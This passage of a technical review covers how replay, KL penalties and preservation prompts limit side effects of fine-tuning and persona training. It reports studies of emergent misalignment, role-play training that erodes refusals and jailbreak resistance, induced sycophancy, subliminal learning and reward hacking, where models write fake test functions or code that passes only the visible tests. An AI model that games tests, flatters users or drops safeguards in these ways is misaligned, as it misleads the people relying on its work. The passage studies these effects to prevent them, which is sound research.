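The table shows how much Qwen3.5-9B forgot after training on German, measured by the rise in loss on held-out text from the replay pool and the drop in accuracy across four groups of multiple-choice tests.

| Replay share of training | Rise in loss | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.420 | 10.8 |
| 17%, fixed | 0.035 | 5.2 |
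| 32%, fixed | 0.019 | 3.9 |
| 16%, chosen by Replay on Demand | 0.028 | 6.1 |

Replay on Demand did better than 17% fixed replay on the pool loss but worse on the tests. The same reversal occurred with Qwen3.5-4B, but not with Nemotron, whose own data made up the pool. Thede and colleagues attribute the reversal to the mismatch between the pool and the Qwen models. Qwen3.5-9B started with a higher loss on the pool than Nemotron (1.02 against 0.90), so changes in that loss were a noisier sign of what Qwen was losing. However, the two models split text into tokens differently, so their losses are not strictly comparable. The shortfall on the tests was clearest in reasoning, where accuracy fell by about 10 points without replay and about 6 with Replay on Demand.

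Each setting was run only once, so a one-point gap means little by itself, but larger differences are harder to dismiss. Fixed replay at 17% removed 92% of the rise in loss but only about half of the drop in accuracy, so a low loss on the preservation text is weak evidence that the model has kept its abilities. Thede and colleagues also point out that their method can't protect anything missing from the pool, because it has no examples with which to detect the damage.

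### General chat

General chat prompts cover common requests, such as explanations, drafts and everyday advice. They usually include few harmful requests, few users who insist on a false claim and little role-play.

*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* compares several ways of choosing chat examples. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on four harmful datasets: insecure code and subtly bad legal, medical and security advice. Each training set had 5,400 examples. They then asked the models eight general questions, each in three formats. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Answers that scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence counted as misaligned, and those below 50 for coherence counted as incoherent.

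The preservation prompts came from the harmless part of WildGuardMix, a mostly synthetic instruction dataset. The researchers mixed them in evenly, in four versions:

- randomly chosen examples with the dataset's own answers;
- examples chosen by a perplexity gap, explained below;
- examples chosen the same way, with refusals removed;
- randomly chosen prompts with new answers from the original Qwen model, which makes the data on-policy.

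Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average loss per token. The selection method looks for answers that the original model predicts well and misaligned models predict badly, using the score

s = (L_mis − L_orig) / (L_orig + ε),

where L_orig is the original model's average loss per token on the answer and L_mis is the mean of the same loss over several misaligned models. The small constant ε stops answers with a very low original loss from dominating the ranking. Here is an invented example with ε = 0.1.

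| Candidate answer | L_orig | L_mis | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to see a doctor | 0.80 | 1.40 | 0.67 |
| A pancake recipe | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| A one-word answer | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

The medical answer ranks first because its perplexity is 2.2 under the original model and 4.1 under the misaligned ones. Without ε, the one-word answer would score 2.0 and rank first instead, although its loss hardly differs between the models.

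To protect a model against one harmful dataset, the researchers scored the candidates with models trained on the other harmful datasets, so the selection never used the data it had to counteract. They estimate that ranking 10,000 candidates for a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with 80 GPU-hours for a hundred fine-tuning runs that could all use the ranking.

Many of the top-ranked examples were refusals, because misaligned models often fail to refuse. The researchers noticed that these examples made answers to general questions less coherent, so they dropped every example whose answer had a word such as "sorry" or "cannot" in its first ten words.

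The table shows the percentage of misaligned and incoherent answers to the general questions, averaged over the four harmful datasets. The number of added examples is 5% or 50% of the number of harmful ones.

| Mixed-in examples | Misaligned, 5% added | Incoherent, 5% added | Misaligned, 50% added | Incoherent, 50% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.2 | 18.5 | 0.4 | 26.4 |
| Perplexity gap | 2.3 | 17.0 | 0.2 | 16.8 |
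| Perplexity gap, no refusals | 1.0 | 13.4 | 0.2 | 13.4 |
| Random prompts, original model's answers | 2.4 | 12.9 | 0.5 | 13.3 |

With nothing added, 18.8% of answers were misaligned and 18.1% incoherent. The researchers recommend the perplexity gap with refusals removed at 5%, or about 270 examples. It reduced emergent misalignment by 94.3%, taking the mean of the reductions on the four datasets. On the same basis, random examples achieved 87% and the perplexity gap alone 88%, so nearly all of the advantage appeared only once the refusals were gone. (The paper's main table lists on-policy results that match its 20% runs. The figures here come from its 5% and 50% runs.)

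With Qwen2.5-32B, 5% was less effective. Misaligned answers fell from 30.3% to 5.2% with random examples, to 4.5% with examples selected by perplexity gap and the refusal filter, and to 11.3% with the perplexity gap alone. At 50%, the filtered version reached 0.3% and random examples 1.0%. Each figure is the average of four single runs, so the small differences may be noise, but the results don't support perplexity selection without the filter.

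The source of the answers mattered more for coherence. Adding more of WildGuardMix's own answers at random made the 7B model less coherent, while adding more of the original model's answers (on-policy mixing) did not. For the 32B model, 1.8% of answers were incoherent with 5% on-policy mixing, compared with 7.4% with 5% random mixing and 7.7% with nothing added. Coherence also affects the misalignment figures, because an incoherent answer can't count as misaligned. The paper does not include the obvious combination of selecting prompts by the perplexity gap and having the original model answer them.

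Unlike the paper's KL penalty, all four versions left the models about as likely to give harmful answers in the domain they were trained on. General chat can therefore confine a behaviour to a narrow subject without preventing the model from learning it, at least when the subject is as distinct as insecure code or medical advice.

A persona developer could use the same score with models already trained on other personas instead of the misaligned ones. This would identify chat examples that persona training tends to disturb, without the developer having to list behaviours in advance. The top-ranked examples would probably include refusals and careful answers, but also plain answers that lack personality. Preserving the plain answers would help a developer limit where the trait appears, but would be counterproductive if the trait is meant to appear everywhere.

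### Refusals and safety prompts

Harmful requests paired with refusals cover behaviour that general chat rarely brings out. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested such examples in role-play training, which is much closer to persona fine-tuning than training on bad medical advice is. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B separately on 95 characters, and the average refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 98.5% to 74.8%. It fell most for villains. The model trained as Freddy Krueger refused only 23.5% of harmful requests and the Gaston model 44.7%, while the Stephen Hawking model refused 88.9%.

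They then used ten of the characters to compare two ways of protecting refusals. Their own method applies a KL penalty to the role-play examples that seem most likely to weaken safety. The other, from Bianchi and colleagues, mixes safety examples into the training data.

To find these examples, they calculate each answer's probability under two system prompts. One describes the character, and the other adds unsafe instructions to the same description. They compare both probabilities with the original model's and flag the answer if the unsafe prompt raises it more. The original model's probability cancels out, so the method flags answers that are more probable with the unsafe instructions than without them. It flagged 41% of Gaston's examples and 20% of Hawking's. Gaston's flagged lines were more abrasive and exaggerated than the rest, while Hawking's had less of the character in them.

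The table shows refusal rates averaged over three sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Before training (%) | Role-play training (%) | With safety examples (%) | With KL on flagged examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.1 | 73.0 | 76.7 | 87.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.3 | 81.3 | 82.7 | 92.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.1 | 91.4 | 87.8 | 95.2 |

Safety examples helped Llama and Qwen slightly and made Gemma worse. The KL penalty recovered more than half of the loss in all three models, and role-play scores stayed within about half a point of ordinary training. Jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals, were harder to resist. Llama refused 78.8% of them before training and 46.1% afterwards. Safety examples raised this to 50.5%, and the KL penalty raised it to 62.5%.

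This doesn't show that refusals make poor preservation data, because the two methods differ in their loss as well as their prompts. Zhao and colleagues did not test a KL penalty on harmful requests, which would have separated the two factors. In a further experiment on Llama, they applied the penalty to the same number of role-play examples, chosen at random instead of flagged as risky. The model refused 82.9% of harmful requests, so about 70% of the improvement did not depend on choosing risky examples. However, the role-play score fell from 26.6 to 25.6 with random examples, whereas it was 26.9 with the flagged ones.

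Zhao and colleagues measured safety only by refusals, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. Bianchi and colleagues found over-refusal with larger amounts of safety data, which is a reason to include harmless requests that sound dangerous, paired with helpful answers. Refusal prompts also don't cover the model's honesty or how it treats an upset user.

### Prompts that test other traits

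Some traits appear only in particular situations. Sycophancy, for example, appears when a user is wrong, and preservation prompts drawn from general chat or refusals may not include that situation.

Azarbal and colleagues produced sycophancy as a side effect of training on harmless data. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which is the largest number that divides both exactly. In some examples the user asked for the answer. In others the user proposed an answer and asked the model to confirm it. Every proposed answer was correct, so the model never saw an example in which it should disagree.

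The model's arithmetic improved, including on remainder problems, which the data didn't include. It also began to confirm wrong answers about divisors, other mathematics, capital cities and medicine, and the effect was largest in mathematics. Azarbal and colleagues counted only questions that the model answered correctly when asked directly, so ignorance doesn't explain the agreement.

The preservation data consisted of conversations in which a user names the wrong capital city and the assistant corrects them. This is a narrow proxy for the general habit of disagreeing with users who are wrong. The KL and activation penalties both looked promising, but gradient projection gave the best balance of mathematical ability and resistance to sycophancy. This ranking is unreliable because the 95% confidence intervals were wide even with six runs per method, and the results of ordinary fine-tuning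 also varied a great deal.

Only corrections about greatest common divisors, not those about more distant subjects, protected the model against sycophancy on greatest common divisors. Azarbal and colleagues call the link between how close the subject is and how well the corrections work anecdotal. If it holds, a developer can't protect honesty with a few dozen examples from one subject, and needs examples of it from across the subjects that users will raise.

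A list of traits can also miss the ability to play other characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) tested this ability in GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models, comparing the original models with versions fine-tuned on insecure code and on secure code. Each model played 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora. In each role, it rated 30 items about moral values from 0 to 5, ten times per item.

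The original GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers. This rose to 73% after training on insecure code and 48% after training on secure code, so its characters' opinions became less nuanced. Costa and Vicente also measure the characters' consistency, as the inverse of the average standard deviation across repeated answers. Across the four models, consistency fell by 75% after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code.

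In persona-model collapse, the model's internal distinctions between characters deteriorate. This differs from a change in the assistant's own character, though the two can happen together. MMLU accuracy did not fall detectably in any of the four models after training on insecure code, so that benchmark would not have revealed the problem.

The results for secure code matter most for persona fine-tuning because they show that harmless data can do some of this damage. The amount of damage depends on the test and the training settings. GPT-4o's answers to a personality questionnaire were no more extreme after training on secure code, but their consistency fell by 57%. Two Qwen models trained on good medical advice, with a lower learning rate and larger batches, lost 26% of their consistency.

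This would be a serious side effect in a product that lets users choose between personalities. Users rarely ask a model to play someone else in ordinary chat, so a preservation set made of chat may not prevent it. Costa and Vicente propose adding an objective that preserves the distribution of answers the original model gives to questionnaires while playing a character, and testing it on characters and questions left out of training. Their proposal is for models trained on harmful data, and they have not run the experiment. For persona fine-tuning, the equivalent would be a KL penalty on role-play prompts.

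### Prompts near the target domain

Prompts close to the persona's subject teach the model where the trait should stop, as the unbiased examples did in Wang and colleagues' medical experiments. The original behaviour is also hardest to preserve on these prompts, because the model processes them much like the prompts it is learning to answer differently.

Azarbal and colleagues illustrate this with a toy task. They taught Gemma 2 2B to name the colour of a point from its position and a trigger word. The triggers came from seven categories: objects, animals, actions, foods, positive emotions, negative emotions and random strings. Most categories shared a rule that made some points orange and others green. Random strings had a different rule, which made some points green and others blue. The model learned the whole task perfectly.

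They then fine-tuned the model on a new colour rule for positive-emotion words only. It learned the new rule, but its accuracy on every other category fell to zero. To repair this, they added 20 examples of the old rule for each added trigger.

| Added triggers | One trigger | Five triggers from the same category |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, foods, actions or animals | Correct for that trigger, little gain elsewhere | Gains within the category that spread to others |
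| Negative emotions | Correct for that trigger, little gain elsewhere | Slow gains within the category that rarely spread |
| Random strings | Much of the accuracy on unseen triggers returns | Further gains |

When the preservation prompts included only one food word, such as "pizza", the model gave the right colours for that word but still failed on other foods, because it had learned an exception for a single word. With several food words, recovering the category's old rule was easier than learning a list of exceptions.

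In the toy task, random strings were the furthest from positive emotions, the behaviour being trained, and they helped soonest. The sycophancy experiment involved a different distance: preservation examples worked when they were close to the behaviour they had to protect, and distant ones failed. "Happy" and "sad" are similar enough that a model struggles to change one and keep the other, while a string of random characters is easy to tell from both. The random strings also had a separate colour rule, which may have helped, so distance isn't the only possible explanation.

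This suggests that if a model is meant to be sarcastic only about household matters, legal questions would be easy to protect and gardening questions harder. The developer would need more examples near the boundary, and several different ones from each neighbouring subject. This is an extrapolation from coloured points, and Azarbal and colleagues don't claim that those points capture the full problem.

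### The default system prompt

A preservation prompt can also differ from the training prompts in its system prompt. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* trained models to mention goblins under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". To keep the habit from spreading to other system prompts, it preserved the original model's behaviour on prompts with no added system prompt, using either a forward KL penalty or training data that included the original model's answers. It then measured how often the models mentioned goblins under the training system prompt and, on average, under a range of others.

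| Model | Method | Goblins under training prompt (%) | Goblins under other prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 56.0 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | KL penalty | 61.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original model's answers | 62.7 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 60.1 | 50.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | KL penalty | 64.0 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original model's answers | 64.7 | 5.4 |

Preserving behaviour in one context protected it in many others, without weakening the trained habit. The researchers attribute this to a default persona that influences the model's behaviour under every system prompt, so keeping that persona intact limits what can spread to other contexts. The two methods did about equally well, as expected when the original model writes the answers.

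Containment was weaker for cheating by writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. Under other system prompts, Llama's cheating rate fell from 87% to about 25%, and Qwen's from 70% to about 10%.

In a reinforcement learning test of the same idea, Qwen3-4B could earn full reward on programming problems by writing a fake test function. Ordinary training produced this cheat in 42% to 55% of answers, depending on the system prompt. A reverse KL penalty under the default prompt reduced it to at most 0.2%, with accuracy close to that of ordinary training. A KL penalty under the training prompt also stopped the cheating, but accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's. The accuracy gains were small compared with the variation between runs, so the reduction in cheating is the firmer result.

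Preserving behaviour under the default prompt is attractive when a persona is meant for one setting, as OpenAI's "Nerdy" was, but wrong when the new persona should become the default.

### Evidence from character training

Few studies directly test preservation sets in benign character training. The closest are the role-play study, which measured only refusals, and the goblin experiment, which trained a verbal habit. Neither compared chat, refusals, trait tests and role-play as preservation data for the same persona, so the table relies mostly on studies of other kinds of fine-tuning.

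| Preservation prompts | Behaviour protected | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Knowledge and some reasoning | Continued pretraining on legal and German text | Conversation, refusals and character traits; weaker when the text doesn't match the model |
| General chat | Alignment on everyday questions, and coherence if the original model writes the answers | Fine-tuning on harmful code and advice | Situations that seldom arise in chat |
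| Harmful requests with refusals | Some refusals in two of three models | Role-play training | Jailbreaks and other traits; risk of refusing harmless requests |
| Risky persona examples, with a KL penalty | Most refusals | Role-play training | Traits other than refusal |
| Corrections of users' mistakes | Resistance to sycophancy on the same subject | Fine-tuning on greatest common divisors | Distant subjects; results vary widely between runs |
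| Role-play as other characters | Possibly the ability to play them | None; the damage appeared after training on code and medical advice | Untested as preservation data |
| Prompts near the target domain | The limits of the trait | Biased medical choices and a toy colour task | Closest neighbours are hardest to protect |
| Default system prompt | Ordinary behaviour under other system prompts | Training to mention goblins or cheat on code | Conflicts with a persona meant to be the default |

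A developer who wants a trait everywhere could train on the original model's answers to harmful requests and user mistakes, and on in-character answers to ordinary chat. One who wants the trait in a single setting could also keep the original model's answers for general chat and for prompts that use the default system prompt. These combinations are inferred from separate results and still need to be tested.

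### Why the test prompts must differ

With one food word added, the toy model gave the right colours for that word but the wrong ones for other foods. If it had been tested only on new points with that word, it would have seemed to recover completely.

Testing on new prompts of the same kind as those in the preservation set reveals this memorisation. If the set contains corrections about capital cities, the test should include capitals that were not in the training data. The next test should keep the trait but change the subject, for instance to arithmetic or medicine, because protection from sycophancy did not always carry over to other subjects. Tests should also use other system prompts, longer conversations and role-play.

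The behaviours also have to be tested directly, because loss or KL on held-out preservation text only measures how far the model's predictions have moved on that kind of text. For the Qwen models in *Replay on Demand*, the method with the better loss sometimes had the worse test scores. Testing refusal requires the model's own responses to harmful requests, and testing sycophancy requires prompts in which the user is wrong.

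Developers also use tests to choose the preservation data, the anchoring strength and the final model. These tests gradually become part of training, because developers keep whichever version happens to pass them. A second set of prompts that is not used until these choices are made gives a fairer estimate of the final model's behaviour.

Some tests should cover behaviour that seems unrelated to the persona. Ye and colleagues mention a known case in which training on outdated bird names gave a model a 19th-century persona. A developer who tested only bird identification and refusals would have missed that persona.

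## How anchoring strength trades against trait uptake

Raising the anchoring strength keeps the model closer to its reference copy but usually weakens the target trait. How much the trait weakens depends largely on whether the KL penalty applies to the persona prompts or to separate preservation prompts.

### Anchoring on the persona prompts

In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β, the model that maximises the penalised reward gives each answer a probability proportional to p_ref · exp(reward/β), as in the derivation of DPO. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The in-character answer has a reward of 1 and a reference probability of 0.05, and the plain answer has a reward of 0 and a reference probability of 0.95. With β = 0.5, the in-character answer gets a weight of 0.05 · e² ≈ 0.37 and the plain one 0.95, so the trained model answers in character 0.37/(0.37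 + 0.95) ≈ 28% of the time. This share rises to 99.9% with β = 0.1 and falls to 12.5% with β = 1.

The table repeats the calculation for answers that were more or less common before training.

| Probability of the in-character answer before training | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | over 0.999 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| 0.05 | 0.999 | 0.28 | 0.125 |
| 0.001 | 0.96 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| 0.000001 | 0.02 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

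A mildly warm answer, which the reference model might already give 30% of the time, becomes more common even at β = 1. An answer in a pirate accent that starts at one in a million is still rare at β = 0.1. An answer's frequency also changes abruptly as β falls. One that starts at 5% reaches 50% at β = 1/log(19) ≈ 0.34, and most of the change happens within a factor of two or three of that value.

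Only the ratio of reward to β matters in this formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A value of β from a paper with a different reward scale is therefore of little use. The version of GRPO that Elcock and colleagues use divides the rewards in each group of answers by their standard deviation, so multiplying all the rewards by ten changes nothing. The developer then has to judge β against the spread within a group.

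Supervised training with a forward KL penalty weakens the trait more gradually. At λ = 0.1, as calculated earlier, an in-character token can still reach a probability of about 91%. But the penalty's effect compounds over an answer. If ten tokens each have to be in character, the chance of getting all ten is only 39%.

*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* measured how much anchoring impedes reinforcement learning. The researchers used GRPO to teach Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to reason before answering school mathematics problems, and averaged three runs per setting. The model solved 66% of the test problems before training and 91% after training without a KL penalty. With the penalty's weight β at 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, it solved 88%, 78% and 61%. Copying the reference model would have scored better than the last of these runs, so that run must have optimised its objective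 imperfectly. Alternating the reinforcement-learning batches with supervised batches of general chat reduced accuracy little or not at all, leaving it between 89% and 94%.

*FATE-5* (2026) shows a similar tradeoff when training Llama 3 8B to express chosen levels of the Big Five personality traits. Raising the weight on the trait part of the reward to 2 increased trait accuracy from 75.3 to 78.7 but reduced dialogue naturalness to 32.5. This weight multiplies the reward rather than a KL penalty, so raising it is roughly like lowering β.

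### A sweep on harmful medical advice

The supervised experiments in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* show the trade-off in the most detail. The table shows the runs in which Qwen2.5-7B learned to give harmful medical advice, with the KL penalty measured on the training examples rather than on separate preservation prompts. Harmful medical advice is the target behaviour, and misaligned answers to general questions are the spillover.

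| λ | Misaligned general answers (%) | Misaligned medical answers (%) | Incoherent medical answers (%) | Misaligned share of coherent medical answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.75 | 51.73 | 32.07 | 76 |
| 0.01 | 15.38 | 53.43 | 26.90 | 73 |
| 0.03 | 10.25 | 52.53 | 19.97 | 66 |
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 35.77 | 3.54 | 37 |
| 0.3 | 0.00 | 6.60 | 0.25 | 7 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 1 |

The researchers settled on λ = 0.1, which cut general misalignment from 19.75% to 1.58% and medical misalignment from 51.73% to 35.77%. The medical figures understate the loss of uptake because, without the penalty, nearly a third of the medical answers were incoherent and so couldn't count as misaligned. Among coherent medical answers (last column), the harmful share fell from 76% to 37%. The penalty therefore roughly halved the uptake, though it also made the model much more coherent.

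Even so, spillover fell faster than uptake. The scoring threshold could explain part of this, because an answer counts as misaligned only if the judge scores it below 30, and a small improvement can lift many borderline answers over that line. A rough correction is to assume the underlying scores are normally distributed with a constant spread and calculate how far the average must have moved. By this estimate, λ = 0.1 reduced the shift in the average score by about 30% for coherent medical answers and about 60% for coherent general answers. So the penalty seems to have made the training more selective as well as weaker.

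The best λ varied between datasets. With insecure code, λ = 0.03 removed 87% of the general misalignment and hardly affected the rate of insecure answers. With harmful legal advice, the same λ removed only 27%, and at λ = 0.1 uptake of the legal advice fell by more than half. Qwen2.5-32B, trained with the same settings, behaved much like the smaller model on medical advice at λ = 0.1. Its general misalignment fell from 35.4% to 2.5%, and its medical misalignment from 64.3% to 37.7%. All these figures come from single runs.

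The same λ had very different effects on harmless tasks. It stopped the model from learning algebra with swapped operators. With ordinary operators, the model solved 48.2% of the problems with the penalty and 37.0% without it, compared with 40.8% before any training. In Faroese question answering, it scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without. If the difference comes from how probable the right answers were before training, a persona developer can guess how much the penalty will hinder learning the persona by calculating how probable the in-character answers are under the reference model.

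### Anchoring on separate prompts

When the penalty applies to separate preservation prompts, the trade-off depends on how closely the trait and the behaviour to be preserved are linked inside the model. Two toy models illustrate the extremes, though neither describes a real language model.

In the first, training can change a single number a, which is also the trait uptake. Full uptake is a = 1. Every unit of uptake causes c units of spillover on the preservation prompts. The loss is

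½(1 − a)² + ½λ(ca)²,

where the first term rewards uptake and the second penalises spillover. Setting the derivative to zero gives

uptake = 1/(1 + λc²) and spillover = c/(1 + λc²).

For c, the table uses 0.27, the median ratio of off-target to on-target movement that Hunter and colleagues measured.

| λ | Uptake | Spillover | Spillover per unit of uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
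| 1 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.27 |

The ratio of trait to spillover never improves. At λ = 10, anchoring removes 42% of the spillover but also 42% of the trait. The developer could have got the same result by stopping ordinary training early or by averaging the trained weights with the original ones.

The second toy model adds another number, b, which affects only the target trait. Uptake is now a + 0.2b, while spillover is still 0.27a. Because of the factor of 0.2, increasing b raises uptake more slowly than increasing a, so ordinary training from a = b = 0 mostly increases a. It reaches full uptake with a spillover of 0.26, almost as much as before.

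With any positive λ, the loss is lowest at a = 0 and b = 5, where uptake is complete and there is no spillover at all. The trade-off has vanished. But the model takes a long time to get there, because the fast route is the one the penalty blocks. With λ = 10 and a learning rate of 0.1, the course of training is:

| Training steps | Uptake | Spillover |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
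| 2,000 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

After 50 steps, the results look almost the same as in the first toy model, and a developer who stopped there would conclude that the penalty only weakens the trait. A fair test of a strong penalty therefore needs more steps than ordinary fine-tuning. This may also be why the KL penalty in Azarbal and colleagues' medical experiment worked better with longer training.

A real model has billions of parameters and presumably has many routes that affect only the target and many that also affect the behavior being preserved. It has fewer routes that affect only the target when the preservation prompts closely resemble the persona prompts or when it lacks spare capacity.

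### Penalising one direction of change

A KL penalty discourages every change on its prompts, wanted or not. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, penalise only movement towards a particular unwanted trait. They studied subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that show no sign of it. They used a system prompt to make Qwen2.5-7B misaligned, had it write number sequences, and then trained a fresh copy of the model only on those sequences. The copy gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time.

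The method finds the unwanted direction by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to a fixed set of answers under the misaligned prompt and under neutral prompts. The differences yield weights that turn the model's log probabilities on those answers into one number. During training, the penalty is zero while this number stays within a narrow band around its starting value. Outside the band, the penalty grows with the square of the distance.

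The targeted penalty reduced misaligned answers to 6.4% with no loss of accuracy on the number task. When Liu and colleagues tried a range of KL penalties, reaching the same misalignment rate lowered accuracy by about 12 points. The targeted penalty did lower accuracy by 3.5 to 4.3 points in Llama 3.1 8B, where the hidden traits were preferences for owls and other animals.

The method would suit a developer who knows, for example, that training for warmth makes the model sycophantic. It can't protect against an unwanted trait nobody anticipated. Liu and colleagues list large or unknown sets of traits as an open problem, along with the possibility that longer training could bypass the measured direction. A penalty on general preservation prompts is less precise but doesn't require the developer to predict the side effect.

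### Smaller changes don't always mean a better trade-off

Studies often report how much a penalty limited changes in the model, with less attention to how much the model learned. The July 2026 study of 15 aspects of behaviour by Elcock and colleagues is an example. The table shows their results for the two models trained with a KL penalty, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B, over 112 combinations of model, task and behavioural score. A score counts as unchanged if statistical analysis shows it is within five points of the original, and as shifted if the analysis shows it is outside that range.

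| β | Average change (points) | Shifted | Unchanged | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 | 33 | 47 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 | 30 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 | 27 | 35 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 13 | 46 | 53 |

The weakest penalty made little difference, while the strongest halved the average size of the change, whether improvement or deterioration. Each setting was run only once, and sampling noise would keep this average above zero even if nothing had really changed, so the true reduction could be larger than half.

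Elcock and colleagues do not report how well the models did at mathematics or programming for each β, so their result could fit either toy model. The penalty might have protected behaviour without hurting task performance, or it might have halved both the change in behaviour and the gain on the task.

They also trained four models with GRPO, using a β of only 0.005. The models' behavioural scores changed by 1.53 points on average, compared with 4.96 for ordinary SFT. Behaviour changed less even though the penalty weight was a hundred times smaller, probably because the models were learning from their own answers. β is therefore a poor guide to how closely a model will stay to its reference unless the training method is the same.

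*Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured both sides of the trade-off. The study trained two models of about four billion parameters on recordings of AI agents fixing software, using the same data for every method. The target test was SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, and three other tests measured science knowledge, tool use and code writing. The table shows how many problems the models solved.

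| Model and method | Target (of 89) | Science (of 198) | Tool use (of 200) | Code writing (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | 54 | 151 | 111 | 60 |
| SFT | 59 | 133 | 100 | 48 |
| SFT with KL penalty | 57 | 130 | 105 | 44 |
| Turn-by-turn anchoring | 59 | 150 | 111 | 61 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, untrained | 18 | 131 | 102 | 92 |
| SFT | 31 | 127 | 48 | 82 |
| SFT with KL penalty | 16 | 133 | 83 | 87 |
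| Turn-by-turn anchoring | 27 | 131 | 110 | 85 |

The penalty, again measured on the training data, cut the KL from the original model by about 40% in Qwen3.5 and by 55% in Qwen3. Li and colleagues conclude that this did not protect the models' other abilities, but that is true only of Qwen3.5, which forgot about as much with the penalty as without it. In Qwen3, the penalty improved all three of the other scores, and tool use recovered from 48 to 83. However, Qwen3 learned nothing about the target task and ended slightly below its starting score.

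The paper's own method, turn-by-turn anchoring, varies the strength of the penalty within each recording. The original model scores each turn twice, once normally and once with a hint that reveals the agent's next action. If the hint makes the turn's tokens much more probable, the method trains strongly on that turn. Otherwise, it keeps the trained model's predictions for that turn close to the original model's.

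Suppose a turn has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.8 without the hint and 0.7 and 0.8 with it. The hint raises the probabilities by 0.3 in total, out of a possible (1 − 0.4) + (1 − 0.8) = 0.8. The training target then puts a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 on the recorded tokens and 0.625 on the original model's probabilities, which corresponds to a λ of 0.625/0.375 ≈ 1.67 for that turn.

To check whether varying the weight mattered, Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5 with the same weight of 0.35 on every turn, roughly the average under their method. This model stayed about as close to the original, with a KL of 0.0057 per token against 0.0080 for their method. It solved fewer target problems (50 against 59) and science problems (140 against 150), but more coding problems (72 against 61). Some of these gaps could be chance, since there were few problems and few training runs. They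 are still a good reason not to treat KL as a substitute for behavioural tests, because two models equally far from the reference can have changed in different ways.

The scoring method might also work on persona data, with a description of the persona as the hint. Training would then be strongest on the parts of an answer that the persona explains, such as a sarcastic aside, and weakest on incidental phrasing.

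### When retain data help the model learn

Retain data can sometimes increase uptake. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (March 2026) tested this with 150-million-parameter language models pretrained on web text and then fine-tuned on four million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. The researchers varied the share of web text during fine-tuning and measured the loss on new text from the target domain. When they increased the share, they shortened pretraining to keep the total number of steps the same.

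In all three domains, the best share of web text was above zero. The researchers measure the gain as data efficiency, which is how many times as much target data ordinary fine-tuning would need to reach the same loss. At each domain's best share, data efficiency ranged from 1.09 for code to 1.87. The figure of 2.06 mentioned earlier comes from a separate set of runs, in which pretraining and fine-tuning shared a single learning-rate schedule.

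Two tests used larger models and more realistic tasks. In one, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct learned to navigate websites from a limited number of demonstrations, and mixing in general instruction data raised its accuracy by up to 4.5 points from 32.9%. In the other, Llama 3.1 8B trained on 200 million tokens of Basque, and replaying general web text during training raised its accuracy on Basque questions by up to two points.

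The researchers offer two possible explanations. The loss jumps in the first few steps of fine-tuning, and replay makes the change of data less sudden and leaves more steps to recover. Replay may also reduce overfitting to a small dataset, in which the model learns the data's accidental features along with its real ones. They illustrate this with a linear regression in 400 dimensions, where adding old data points greatly reduced the error from fitting a few noisy new ones.

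Replay helps only up to a point. That point came at a lower amount of replay for code, which the researchers' web text excluded, than for instructions, which resembled the web text more. If the model had already seen three-quarters of the target data in pretraining, replay stopped helping and sometimes made the loss worse.

Persona datasets are often small, so overfitting is a concern, and a little retain data may well improve uptake on new prompts. But sarcasm and warmth are common in pretraining text, and replay helped least in that situation. Lower held-out loss also doesn't guarantee trait uptake, because a model can get better at predicting sarcastic text and still not be sarcastic when a user asks a question.

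### Choosing the anchoring strength and the retain ratio

Before choosing the anchoring strength λ, the developer should decide how to measure uptake and spillover, and how much uptake the product needs. A developer who looks at the results first can easily settle for whatever uptake remains. The model before fine-tuning and a model fine-tuned with λ = 0 mark the two ends of the scale.

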